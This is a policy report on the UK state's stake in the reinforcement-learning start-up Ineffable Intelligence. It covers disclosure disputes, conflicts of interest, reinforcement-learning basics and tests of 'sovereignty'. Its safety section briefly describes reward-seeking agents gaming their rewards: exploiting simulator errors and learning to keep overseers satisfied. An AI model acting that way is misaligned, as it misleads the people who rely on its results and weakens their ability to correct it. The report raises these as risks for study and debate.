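The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone ask a public body for information it holds. The body can refuse if disclosure would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests, but it must show that the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. People who disagree with a refusal can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and then appeal to a tribunal.

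The Commissioner has recently sided with public investors on this point. In the ICO's *British Business Bank* (2025), a decision about the bank's Enterprise Capital Funds, he accepted that the bank could withhold some information as commercially sensitive. The ICO's *National Wealth Fund* (2026) allowed another state investor to withhold everything it held about a partnership with a fund manager.

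The business department refused to confirm or deny that it held certain information about some companies. The Commissioner accepted this in October 2025 because confirming or denying could itself harm the companies, according to *George Greenwood v The Information Commissioner & Anor*, the tribunal case that followed. The government has already confirmed its investment in Ineffable, so only the details remain in dispute. But these decisions suggest that a request for the amount would be hard to win.

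Requests about the fund's conditions have been more successful. Darling's *Who owns the future?*, a New Statesman article of July 2026, cites replies to his organisation, The New Contract, and reports that the government attached no conditions to the fund's investments. He said this left the government "helpless" to stop companies moving abroad or selling themselves to a large technology firm. The replies partly answer a question raised in April by the law firm Bristows, which noted that other national funds often ask companies to keep their research in the country and that it was unclear what Sovereign AI would ask for.

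Darling's "no conditions" most likely means that companies made no promises to serve a public purpose, such as staying in Britain. This fits the announcements about Ineffable, which mention no such promise. He cannot mean that the fund has no contractual rights, because the government announced rights of first refusal.

### Who decides and which interests they declare

Narayan also said in the written answer that an independent investment committee takes "the vast majority" of the fund's decisions, with authority from the board of British Technology Investments. The board may decide exceptional cases itself, and a separate strategy board oversees the programme. Narayan had also been asked what role ministers and the fund's chair would play in approving investments, but did not mention either in the answer or say who approved the investment in Ineffable, which the unit chose before its public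 launch.

The fund's managing partner, Suzanne Ashman, was not yet in that job when the state invested in Ineffable. Sovereign AI (2026) announced in May that Ashman, formerly a partner at the venture firms LocalGlobe and Latitude, would lead the fund. She was chosen from more than 60 candidates in a three-month competition, and ministers had no say in the result, according to UK Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026). At the time of the investment, the unit's public leaders were its chair, James Wise, and its head of ventures, Josephine Kant.

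Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) states that Ashman takes no part in decisions that may involve a real or perceived conflict with her personal or financial interests. She agreed the safeguards with the permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant. Despite its title, the page does not list her interests, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions she should avoid.

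In October 2026 the news site The Nerve asked the business department about Ashman's investments in AI companies. *Revealed* (Williamson, 2026) reported on 4 December that the department had refused because answering would cost too much, but had attached her private declaration to the email by mistake. The declaration lists "carried interest", a share of a fund's profits that goes to its managers, in 17 investment vehicles of her former firms.

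Williamson found that three of these vehicles relate to CuspAI and Olix, both of which the Sovereign AI Fund has backed since Ashman's appointment. Ashman also invested directly in a third company that the fund supports. Former venture investors often keep such interests, and holding them does not show that she influenced a decision. Under the published rule, she should have taken no part in decisions about those companies. The public can check whether she complied only if the fund publishes her interests and a record of when she stood aside.

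LocalGlobe and Latitude are not among Ineffable's named investors. The rule could still matter later, since the fund may have to decide whether to buy more Ineffable shares or accept an offer for the ones it has.

### Secrecy and accountability for public money

A state investor has good reasons to keep some details private. If founders knew the most that the fund had ever paid, they might ask for the same. Some companies might also refuse its money if they expected their contracts to become public, and the fund would then lose good investments to private investors that can promise confidentiality.

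These reasons are weak grounds for withholding the amount invested in Ineffable. The company's own lawyers published the valuation, and the bank announced its $20 million on the same day without apparent harm. Disclosing the fund's figure would therefore reveal little about the price of the shares. It might help other founders in negotiations by showing how much the fund was willing to spend on one company, but the fund already advertises its usual range.

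Secrecy makes it harder for the public to judge the investment. Narayan said the government would judge the fund's value for money partly by how well it anchors companies in Britain and attracts private capital. Without knowing the amount invested, outsiders cannot calculate the return or see whether the fund exceeded its normal limit to back a company that already had plenty of private money. They also cannot tell what the state obtained besides shares, because the terms are undisclosed.

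Parliament's auditor, the National Audit Office, offers some protection because it can examine government spending without publishing every contract. The government could also publish each amount after a year or two, when it would be less useful to founders negotiating with the fund. It could immediately disclose any commitments about headquarters and research, since these reveal nothing about the price.

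## The self-learning AI that the state has backed

When the state bought its shares, Ineffable had a research plan but no product. The company wants to build its superlearner using only reinforcement learning, and the UK government said publicly that it would "discover new knowledge - not just repeat patterns from human data". Silver's earlier systems discovered new strategies in board games, where a computer can play millions of practice games and the winner is always clear. Ineffable now has to make the same method work in areas where practice is slow and success is hard to measure.

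### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, which can be a game, a simulator or the real world. It learns in a loop:

1. The agent observes the current state, such as the position of the pieces on a board.
2. It chooses an action, such as a move.
3. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that measures success.
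4. The agent updates its behaviour so that it chooses actions with high rewards more often.

The agent "learns for itself" in that nobody shows it the right action, but people still choose the reward and so decide what it will pursue.

A good action may pay off only much later, as when a chess player gives up a piece to win the game. The agent therefore tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

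G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next action, r₂ the reward for the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards.

Suppose an agent in a maze can go left or right. The left path pays 2 points on the first move and nothing afterwards. The right path pays nothing for two moves and 5 points on the third. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

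Left: 2

Right: 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 4.05

The right path is better, although a less patient agent with γ = 0.5 would value it at only 1.25 and go left. At first the agent does not know any of this. Say it correctly values the left path at 2 but guesses that the right path is worth 1. It tries the right path, gets a return of 4.05 and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards that result:

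1 + 0.1 × (4.05 − 1) = 1.305

After four tries the estimate passes 2, and the agent starts to prefer the right path. Until then, it had to keep trying a path that looked worse, which researchers call exploration. Exploration becomes very hard when rewards are rare. Large systems use a neural network instead of a list of estimates because they encounter too many states to list.

### How language models learn

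A language model, by contrast, starts with pretraining, in which its developer trains it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human text. The text supplies the right answers, so the developer needs no environment or reward. The model learns facts, languages and methods of reasoning that people took centuries to work out.

Leading language models now combine both kinds of learning. After pretraining, developers add reinforcement learning, with rewards from human ratings or from automatic checks, such as whether a program runs or a mathematical answer is correct. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) names PPO and GRPO as two of the standard learning rules for this step.

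Ineffable therefore differs from its rivals mainly by skipping the first stage, pre-training. Huang and Lin describe its approach as "no pre-training, no human data to shortcut the system". The government's description was less precise. It contrasted Ineffable's systems with AI "trained only on vast amounts of existing data", but the leading language models are no longer trained that way either.

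### The results behind Silver's programme

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from their games, and then let it improve by playing against itself. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one, according to *The meaning of AlphaGo, the AI program that beat a Go champ* in Maclean's. Its most famous play was Move 37 in the second game, which human experts would have rejected. Lightspeed's *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026) presents the move as proof that a system can generate knowledge its designers lack.

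Silver's team then removed the human games. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself, so its opponent improved along with it. Huang and Lin write that this change raised the system's Elo rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. Elo measures playing strength, and a player 1,300 points behind would expect to win fewer than one game in a thousand.

But Huang and Lin give too much credit to the removal of human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better neural network. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185, above AlphaGo Master at 4,858, which had the same kind of network but started from human games. Most of the improvement over the 2016 program therefore came from other changes.

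AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It taught itself all three games "from nothing but the rules", as Stanciuc (2026) writes in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its successor, MuZero, started without the rules and learned how each game worked by playing it.

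AlphaProof applied the method to mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, so it can be rewarded for each valid proof. According to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), DeepMind gave it about a hundred thousand human proofs, and it then generated a hundred million more. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A second DeepMind system solved a fourth, and together they reached silver-medal standard. AlphaProof also started from a pretrained language model, so DeepMind's biggest step beyond games with this method still relied on human data.

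A learning rule is the formula that turns an agent's experience into changes in its behaviour. People usually design these rules by hand, although computers had discovered a few by 2020. In the latest result, from 2025, researchers including Junhyuk Oh, who now leads reinforcement learning at Ineffable, used a computer to find a stronger one. Many agents learned in different environments with the same rule, and the computer kept adjusting it so that the agents would earn more reward. The final version, Disco103, outperformed PPO and other hand-designed rules on Atari and ProcGen, two standard sets of video games.

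Luo later tested Disco103 in small, controlled environments. In Catch, where the agent moves a paddle under a falling ball, Disco103 still learned well when Luo made every reward a thousand times smaller or larger. This is useful because rewards in real tasks come in very different units. But Disco103 did little better than older rules in DeepSea, where the agent earns the main reward only after a long series of correct moves. With a series of 12 moves, Disco103 solved the task in 12 of 15 runs, while two older rules each solved it in 11. All three became unreliable when the series was longer. A computer can therefore improve on human-designed learning rules, but Disco103 has not solved the problem of rare rewards.

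### The argument of "Welcome to the Era of Experience"

Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published the reasoning behind Silver's programme in April 2025, several months before Ineffable existed. They argue that AI is running out of useful human data because developers have already used most of the best sources or soon will. They also argue that a system cannot learn from human writing what no human has discovered. In their view, it needs data that improves as the system gets stronger, and its own experience can provide this.

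Silver and Sutton expect future agents to differ from the language models of early 2025 in four ways:

- They will keep learning for months or years, while a chatbot carries little over from one conversation to the next.
- They will act through sensors, software and laboratory equipment as well as through conversation.
- Their rewards will measure what their actions led to, such as a pupil's exam results or the strength of a new material.
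- They will plan by predicting the consequences of their actions, and may reason in ways that do not resemble human thought.

The argument depends most on the third point. When a human expert rates an agent's idea before anyone has tried it, the agent learns to produce ideas that experts already like. Silver and Sutton say this limits what the agent can achieve. An expert in 2016 might well have marked down Move 37, but the game's result rewarded it.

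"Welcome to the Era of Experience" also describes how people could steer a self-learning agent. A user might ask for help to get fitter, and a second neural network would turn the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and daily steps. If the user was unhappy with the results, the network would adjust the reward, so a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning.

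The essay is less radical than Ineffable's plan. Silver and Sutton want experience to become the main source of data, but they do not ask developers to discard human data. They use AlphaProof as an example and describe the new era as "building on today's strong foundations". The essay therefore makes a stronger case for increasing the use of reinforcement learning than for starting without human data.

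### Where the rewards would come from

Silver's successes all come from tasks that a computer can easily run and score. A game has exact rules and a clear winner, and Lean accepts a proof or rejects it. Silver and Sutton admit that earlier game-playing agents did not progress from such closed problems to open-ended ones, where many things matter and the reward is unclear. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) likewise notes that AlphaGo's approach worked in a domain with a well-defined environment and reward. According to *Echo* (2026), AI agents already used in offices and software gather plenty of experience, but no automatic check can determine whether an action achieved what the user really wanted.

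Medicine and engineering, two of the fields the government hopes Ineffable will transform, are harder for a self-learning AI than mathematics. Experiments are slow. A laboratory that ran one every minute would need about 190 years to match the hundred million proofs AlphaProof produced. Experiments can also do harm, so a doctor cannot let an agent try treatments at random. And success is hard to measure with a single number, since a drug that lowers blood pressure may still shorten lives.

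A simulator would solve the problems of speed and harm, and Ineffable seems to have chosen to use one. Huang and Lin write that its agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". Fast AI Jobs (2026) lists a post at the company for a *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes*. Lightspeed mentions "engineering environments" that return signals to the agent, which suggests Ineffable may start with technical tasks a computer can score. Running such worlds takes a great deal of computing power, and Ineffable has made Google Cloud its preferred cloud supplier (Google Cloud, 2026). It is also designing reinforcement learning infrastructure with Nvidia.

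These are hints, and the company has not explained how a simulated world would teach an agent facts about the real one. An agent can learn chess from a simulator because the simulator contains all the rules, but a simulator of the human body contains only the biology that its designers understood well enough to program. An agent might find a new drug by combining known facts in a new way, but it could not discover a mechanism that the designers left out. It might also exploit errors in the simulator and find a drug that works only in the simulation.

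Sutton doubts that simulation is enough. He has since cofounded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast by Sequoia Capital, one of Ineffable's investors, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator and that agents must keep correcting what they have learned. They also call synthetic data "a big mistake". Ineffable could partly meet this objection by training an agent in simulation and then letting it learn from real experiments. Those experiments would still be slow, but the agent might need fewer of them.

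### Whether discovery requires giving up human data

AI trained on human data had already found new results before the investment, although the government's phrase about repeating patterns implies that it cannot. In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch improved the best known answer to a version of the cap set problem, which asks how many points of a grid one can pick without any three lying in a line. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) explains that a language model wrote candidate programs and a second program scored them. In May 2025, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* presented a similar system that found a faster way to multiply certain grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. Both systems use language models pretrained on human text.

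AlphaGo had learned from human games before it played Move 37, which Ineffable's investors celebrate as the beginning of machine discovery.

These cases still support part of Silver's argument. He and Sutton claimed that imitation would fall short "in isolation", and FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also used trial and error, scoring many attempts and building on the best ones. Experience seems to help AI go beyond its human examples, but the two systems are evidence against the stronger claim that human examples prevent discovery.

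Ineffable could still be right that starting without human data works better in the end. AlphaGo Zero did beat the version that began with human games, although human knowledge was easy to skip in Go because the rules fit on a page. Silver and Sutton also warn that an agent trained on human thought may inherit human errors. They write that an agent trained on the ideas of 300 years ago would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms. But an agent that starts from nothing must first rediscover what Newton knew, and all the mathematics before him, which would take a great deal of computing power.

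A computer can also check the results of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, as it can AlphaProof's proofs, so they are much weaker evidence about fields in which checking an idea requires a clinical trial. If Ineffable found a way to learn reliably in those fields, it would have something its rivals also need, whether or not its system had been trained on human text.

### What Ineffable had released by December 2026

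Ineffable does not appear to have released a model, a product or a research result by early December 2026. In June, Stanciuc described it as a company with "grand ambitions and no product". In September it confirmed its new senior hires to Kahn but declined to comment further. By November it had between 11 and 50 employees, according to Fast AI Jobs. A year is a short time for basic research, so the lack of results does not mean that the work is going badly. But without a release, all the public evidence for the superlearner comes from systems that Silver and his colleagues built elsewhere.

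### Safety statements and conditions

An agent that pursues a reward will do whatever earns the most of it, including things its designers did not intend. Designers can often spot this in a game, but they would find it much harder to spot in a system that knows more than they do and reasons in unfamiliar ways.

Silver and Sutton acknowledged several of these dangers in their essay. Agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and systems that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They concluded that learning from experience "will increase certain safety risks" and called for more research. But they also expected three safety benefits:

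- An agent that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and change it.
- People could correct a badly chosen reward step by step as problems appeared.
- Real experiments take time, which might slow down an AI that was improving itself.

The first two benefits depend on people noticing a problem early enough, and on the agent not having simply learned to keep them satisfied. The paper itself says there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", meaning a perfect match between the agent's goals and human ones. Ineffable appears to have chosen simulation, which weakens the third benefit because simulated experience can run as fast as the computers allow. An agent trained in a simulated world without people would also have had little practice in recognising human distress.

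Other researchers think the whole approach is too dangerous. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that unchecked AI agents threaten public safety and security. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system could help discover new knowledge, so Silver's aim does not by itself require an agent that seeks rewards.

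Ineffable does not appear to have published a plan for testing or containing a superlearner. Its private investors have offered general assurances. Index Ventures says it "pushed hard on governance" before investing and was satisfied with Silver's answers, but does not say what he promised. It quotes him saying the company should represent "the best of humanity, for humanity". Lightspeed praises his careful thinking about what it means to release powerful systems. Both firms make more money if Ineffable succeeds, and neither names a test that a system would have to pass before release.

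The public investors said even less. The government's press release and Sovereign AI's announcement both welcome a system that would go beyond human knowledge, but neither discusses its risks. They also don't mention any role for the AI Security Institute, although in April it was part of the same department as the Sovereign AI Unit.

No safety condition on the money is publicly known. The contracts are secret, so one could exist, but the freedom of information replies that Darling cites suggest the fund did not ask for one. The British Business Bank agreed the terms of its own investment separately, and the replies do not cover them.

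## What "sovereign" and "anchored in Britain" mean

The fund that invested in Ineffable has "sovereign" in its name, and the unit that runs the fund called the company "anchored in the UK". Each term covers several facts that can change separately. A company may be registered in London but have American owners, or employ hundreds of people in London but run its software on computers in another country.

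A country has a sovereign capability when it can use and develop a technology without another country's permission. Anchoring concerns a company's location and returns. Britain can have either without the other. A foreign-owned laboratory in London is anchored if its staff and research stay there, but its owner decides who may use its models. Conversely, if the government downloaded a freely copyable foreign model and ran it on its own computers, nobody could take the model away, even though no British company had built it.

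### How ministers have defined sovereignty

In December 2025, a House of Commons committee asked Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, how the government defined sovereign AI capability, how much of it Britain had, and how to measure it. Kendall (2025) replied that it meant having what the UK "needs to become a global leader in AI". She said this required computing infrastructure in Britain and companies that could compete with established ones. She did not offer a measure. The rest of her answer listed spending, such as £8 million for OpenBind, a consortium working on drug discovery.

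Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was no clearer when the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked him about technology sovereignty. In a letter the day before the fund's launch, Narayan (2026) called the topic "complex and multifaceted" and described programmes instead of defining the term. He wrote that the fund would ensure companies "have a stake in Britain", a phrase that could mean anything from a head office to a single laboratory.

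By June he was more specific, saying in an answer published by Parallel Parliament that the fund did not seek "total self-sufficiency" but aimed to increase Britain's "resilience, choice and influence". The International Trade Administration, an American agency that promotes exports, quotes the UK government as saying that sovereign AI is "about leverage, not control". These are aims for a whole country and do not help anyone decide whether a particular company is sovereign or anchored.

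### Seven tests for a company

The table gives checkable tests for both terms. The thresholds "more than half" and "most" are conventions, and a stricter government could set higher ones.

| Test | A company passes if | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | it is a UK company with no parent company abroad | Companies House |
| Ownership | people or bodies in the UK own more than half of its shares | the list of shareholders it files each year |
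| Control | people in the UK can appoint most directors and refuse a sale | its articles and any private shareholder agreement |
| Staff | most employees, including senior researchers, work in the UK | its accounts, job advertisements and payroll |
| Intellectual property | a UK company owns its patents, code and trained models | patent registers and private contracts |
| Computing | its machines are in the UK and nobody abroad can cut them off | its contracts with suppliers |
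| Returns | most of its profits, and the tax on them, stay in the UK | its accounts and tax returns |

Whether a company is anchored in Britain depends mainly on its staff and returns. A sovereign capability depends more on control, intellectual property and computing, which are harder for outsiders to check.

### Ineffable's registration and owners

Ineffable Intelligence Ltd is registered in England and Wales as company number 16865241. The company works in London, but its registered office, a postal address for official letters, is in Altrincham, near Manchester. About 1,400 other companies share that address, according to CorpSignals.

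CorpSignals lists no parent company and one owner with significant control, an individual living in the UK. This doesn't rule out a foreign parent, because the register usually names the person behind a private foreign company rather than the company itself. If Silver held his shares through a US company, the entry could look the same. But Ineffable's own filings suggest it has more than one class of shares, which a subsidiary with a single parent rarely needs, so the investors probably bought shares directly in the British company.

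Most of the named investors are American, but the investors in the April round together own only about 22 per cent of the company. Even if all of them were foreign, and Flying Fish's earlier purchase added a few per cent more, Silver and his staff would still own most of the shares. Ineffable therefore probably passes the tests of registration, ownership and control.

It may not pass the ownership test for long. If Ineffable held two more rounds, each creating a fifth of the shares then in existence, today's holders outside the April round would keep about half of the company:

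78 per cent × 0.8 × 0.8 = 50 per cent

If all the new money came from abroad, foreign investors would own the other half. Silver could still control the company if his shares carried extra votes, as founders' shares sometimes do.

### Staff and intellectual property

Ineffable's senior staff came largely from foreign-owned laboratories. Four "cofounders" came from Google DeepMind and one from InstaDeep, which the German company BioNTech bought in 2023, as Kahn noted. Constantin (2026), in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, observed that Silver was rebuilding a particular DeepMind team from before the laboratory reorganised around Google's Gemini models.

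A researcher who moves from DeepMind's London office to Ineffable adds no job to the British economy. But the researcher leaves a company that Google controls for one that Silver probably controls, which matters more for sovereignty than for anchoring.

Ineffable has not published how many of its staff work in Britain. Its first accounts are due by August 2027, unless it changes its accounting date. They should include the average number of employees, but do not have to include where those employees work.

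Ownership of its inventions is even less visible. Under British law, an employer normally owns the inventions and code its staff create as part of their jobs, so Ineffable Intelligence Ltd probably owns what its London researchers make. It could transfer those rights to another company by contract. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after the first filing, so any application Ineffable has filed since its incorporation would normally stay secret until at least May 2027. Code and trained models do not appear on any public register.

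### Google's machines and Nvidia's chips

On 16 June 2026, Google Cloud announced that Ineffable would use one of its largest clusters of A5X machines. These contain Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system, which links 72 graphics processors so that they can work almost as one. Graphics processors are the chips that do most of the calculation in AI.

Google Cloud described Ineffable as "basing operations in London" but did not say where the machines are, and neither company appears to have disclosed it since. The cluster could be in Britain, since Google has a data centre at Waltham Cross, just north of London, but Google also has many larger sites abroad.

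Putting the machines in Britain would solve only part of the problem. They would be under British law and would keep running if a cable to another country failed. But Google would still operate them, and American authorities could order it, as an American company, to stop serving a customer.

Ineffable might be able to switch to another supplier. Google Cloud calls itself the "preferred" partner, which suggests that Ineffable may also use others. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) calls it the "exclusive" partner, but the companies' own wording is more reliable. Nvidia would be harder to replace, since most rival clouds also rely on its chips. Google and Nvidia also own shares in Ineffable, so each has a reason to keep it running, and each gets back some of its investment as revenue.

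Ineffable clearly fails the computing test. The public supercomputers that the Sovereign AI Unit offers are in Britain, but they could not replace Google's cluster. A single 72-processor system would supply the unit's maximum of a million processor hours in about 19 months, and a hundred such systems would supply it in six days.

### Profits and tax

A company registered in Britain normally pays British corporation tax, at a main rate of 25 per cent, on its worldwide profits. Ineffable is probably making large losses, so it is unlikely to owe this tax for years. It may even receive cash credits, which Britain pays to some loss-making companies that do research. For now, the Treasury's main return is the income tax and national insurance on Ineffable's salaries.

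If Ineffable succeeded, much of the gain would go to its shareholders when they sold their shares. Britain does not usually tax foreign investors on such gains. It would tax Silver's staff if they lived in the country, and the two public investors would receive a small part of the gain. The returns test therefore depends on who owns the company as well as where it makes its profits.

### DeepMind, Arm and Graphcore

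Three British companies that foreign buyers acquired pass some of these tests and fail others.

| Company | Head office | Buyer and year | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | London | Google, 2014 | about £400 million (reported) |
| Arm | Cambridge | SoftBank, 2016 | about £24 billion |
| Graphcore | Bristol | SoftBank, 2024 | about $600 million (reported) |

Britain kept DeepMind's headquarters and much of its research. It also gained from the people who later left, since Silver built his team around former colleagues. But almost all of the increase in DeepMind's value since 2014 went to Google's shareholders, and Google makes the major decisions. In 2023, for example, it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its research group in California. Britain has no special right to use the models that DeepMind's London staff help to build. The state therefore kept what it wanted if its aim was jobs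 and expertise, but not if its aim was control over the technology.

Arm designs the processors in nearly every smartphone and earns fees from the companies that use its designs. Nvidia's Vera processors, which work beside the graphics chips in Ineffable's cluster, also use Arm's technology. This makes Arm the best example of a British business that the rest of the world needs. It is still registered in Britain and run from Cambridge. But in 2023 it listed on New York's Nasdaq exchange, although British ministers had lobbied for London, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, kept about 90 per cent of it.

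Arm's location still gives Britain some influence. In 2022 the company reportedly decided not to sell its most powerful server designs to Alibaba, a Chinese technology group, because it expected Britain and the United States to refuse export licences. Britain could affect that sale without owning any of Arm. But SoftBank receives most of the financial gain and decides where Arm lists and invests.

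Graphcore is the most awkward of these cases for the government. It designed AI chips to compete with Nvidia's, and investors valued it at about $2.8 billion in 2020. It then struggled to win customers, and SoftBank reportedly bought it for less than investors had put in. Better anchoring would not have made more people buy its chips, and the sale may have saved jobs in Bristol. But Britain lost an independent AI chip maker, and in 2026 the Sovereign AI Fund was buying shares in two newer ones, Olix and Fractile.

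Graphcore also shows that a company can keep its headquarters in Britain while growing elsewhere. In October 2025 it announced plans to invest up to £1 billion in India over ten years, with 500 jobs at a new site in Bengaluru. When a peer asked in June 2026 how the government would help growing companies "remain headquartered in the UK", the minister Baroness Lloyd replied that Britain should be the best place "to start, to scale and to stay". Her answer (Parallel Parliament, 2026) listed public computing, procurement and AI Growth Zones, which give companies reasons to stay but do not oblige them to.

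### How many of the fund's companies are American-owned

The freedom of information replies about the fund's lack of conditions also covered who owns the companies. Darling's organisation, The New Contract, published the replies on 7 July 2026. He wrote in the New Statesman the same day that "more than one in three" of the companies the fund had backed were US-owned, but did not name those companies.

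A month earlier, Narayan had counted three companies in which the fund had bought shares and six more to which it had offered computing time. "More than one in three" of these nine means at least four. Darling would surely have said "more than half" if there had been five, so the replies most likely identified four American-owned companies.

Isomorphic Labs is an obvious candidate because Google's parent company, Alphabet, created it. The UK government's *Government’s Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company* calls it "London-founded and headquartered", which describes its location and doesn't conflict with Alphabet's ownership.

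Ineffable is probably not among the four. Its American investors hold too few shares to own it, so it would count as American-owned only if it had an undisclosed American parent. The shareholder list in its first confirmation statement should show whether it does.

Ministers never promised to support only British-owned companies, so Darling's finding does not show that the fund broke its own rules. A separate Sovereign AI grant programme is also open to foreign companies, according to the International Trade Administration. The government seems to care more about where a company works than who owns it. This is a reasonable way to create jobs and expertise, but it means part of the benefit of free public computing goes to shareholders abroad.

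### Three views of what sovereignty is for

George Williamson became head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI and data science, in 2026. He told the Guardian that the country should not depend only on AI systems that it cannot inspect or control, or that others could restrict or "even switch off". *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) connects his warning to June 2026, when the US government temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

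Williamson, who does not want Britain to copy the largest laboratories, suggested that his institute could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups. The coding company Cosine is already trying something similar. According to City AM's *Britain’s first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing*, it plans to train its model, Lumen Sovereign, entirely on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol and let customers run it on their own systems. A foreign government could not easily switch off such a model once a customer had a copy. But Isambard-AI uses Nvidia chips, so Britain would still need American technology to train a successor. Brookings (2026), a report by an American think tank, argues that no country can separate entirely from the global research and supply chains behind AI.

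Ineffable offers little of this protection. It has no system for Britain to use, and if it builds one, it will probably use Google's machines. The government's stake of under 1 per cent does not give it a right to use the company's technology. That would require a separate contract, and neither side has announced one.

The government wants other countries to depend on British companies. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) argues for a "sovereign edge", a few fields in which British companies become indispensable, rather than a "sovereign wall" around every part of AI. One of these fields is "next gen" models, which would include Ineffable's superlearner. A country that others need can bargain for access to what it lacks. This strategy is cheaper than self-sufficiency and more realistic for a medium-sized economy.

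But a company's owners and managers decide how to use its importance, and they may not use it for Britain. The unit calls DeepMind and Arm "standout successes", although both have foreign owners. It does add that companies have too often had to raise money abroad. If Ineffable became as important as Arm and then sold itself to Google, Britain would lose control of it, but the company could still meet the unit's description of success.

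The AI researcher Ross Taylor objects to this way of counting successes, arguing that celebrating DeepMind as British crowded out independent firms. This could happen if ministers thought Britain already had a leading laboratory and so saw less need to help domestic rivals. DeepMind could also use Google's money to outbid smaller companies for researchers.

This argument is hard to test because nobody knows which companies would have existed without DeepMind. DeepMind's training and reputation also helped former staff start companies, and investors backed Ineffable largely because of what Silver had achieved there. But Silver's career partly supports Taylor, because he spent twelve years working for Google before he led a company of his own, and Google owns the systems he built in that time.

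## What could keep the company in Britain

No British law requires a private company to keep its headquarters or laboratories in the country. The government can give Ineffable reasons to stay, and it can intervene in a takeover that threatens national security. But it has no publicly known right to stop Ineffable from moving its research abroad, even though Sovereign AI lists "strategic control" among the things Britain needs to build world-leading AI companies.

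### Shares, later investment and rights of first refusal

The state owns less than 1 per cent of Ineffable, too little to block a sale or a move. It might also be forced to sell its shares. Venture contracts commonly contain a "drag-along" right, which lets a large majority of shareholders accept an offer and make the others sell on the same terms. British company law gives a similar power to a buyer that has already secured 90 per cent of the shares it bid for. The two public investors have already paid, and Ineffable has no known duty to return the money if it leaves Britain.

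The prospect of more money could have a stronger effect. The British Business Bank invests partly to help companies stay in the UK, so a company that moved its headquarters abroad would probably get no more from it. Ineffable could do without that money, since another $20 million would be less than 2 per cent of a round as large as April's. The bank has also not announced any commitment to invest again. The prospect of further investment has more influence on companies that struggle to find private investors.

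A right of first refusal would give the fund the first chance to invest in Ineffable's next funding round. The unit had signed five such agreements by its launch, and Boardwave notes that the unit's share purchases may also include them. The government has not announced one for Ineffable. Such a right could let the fund own more of Ineffable, but not decide where the company operates. A right over new shares would also have no effect if a buyer purchased existing shares from Silver and the other shareholders.

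### Computing time, visas and public contracts

Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* requires companies to do substantial AI research in the UK to qualify for free time on the AI Research Resource. A company that left would lose only its unused hours. Ineffable's allocation is unknown, but the maximum is a million processor-hours. If renting one processor cost $3 an hour, that would be worth $3 million, or about 0.3 per cent of what Ineffable raised in April.

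The ten fast-track visas are worth more for their speed than for the money they save. A second scheme refunds visa costs for UK research jobs, including application fees and the surcharge migrants pay towards the health service. Companies can apply once the fund has bought shares in them, so Ineffable should be eligible. The refunds come to thousands of pounds per person, which is little compared with a senior researcher's salary.

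Visas give a company some reason to stay in Britain. A researcher on a Skilled Worker visa needs a sponsoring employer in the UK, so a company that left would have to arrange new visas elsewhere or lose staff. But someone with a Global Talent visa can change employers freely, so that visa does more to keep the researcher in Britain than to keep the company there.

Public contracts are open to UK-registered small and medium-sized companies that build AI in the UK. Each is worth between £250,000 and £10 million, and a typical one should bring in £1–3 million, according to Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups*. A company that moved its development work abroad could no longer bid. A contract could decide whether a start-up with a few million pounds survives, but even the largest would equal only about 1 per cent of Ineffable's seed round, and Ineffable is not known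 to have won one.

### Investment screening

The government's strongest power does not depend on owning shares. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can review a deal in any part of the economy if they suspect a risk to national security. The buyer can be British or foreign. A review becomes possible when a buyer:

- goes above 25 or 50 per cent of a company's shares or votes, or reaches 75 per cent;
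- gains enough votes to pass or block any type of shareholder resolution;
- gains material influence over the company's policy, even with a smaller stake;
- gains control of an asset such as land, equipment or source code.

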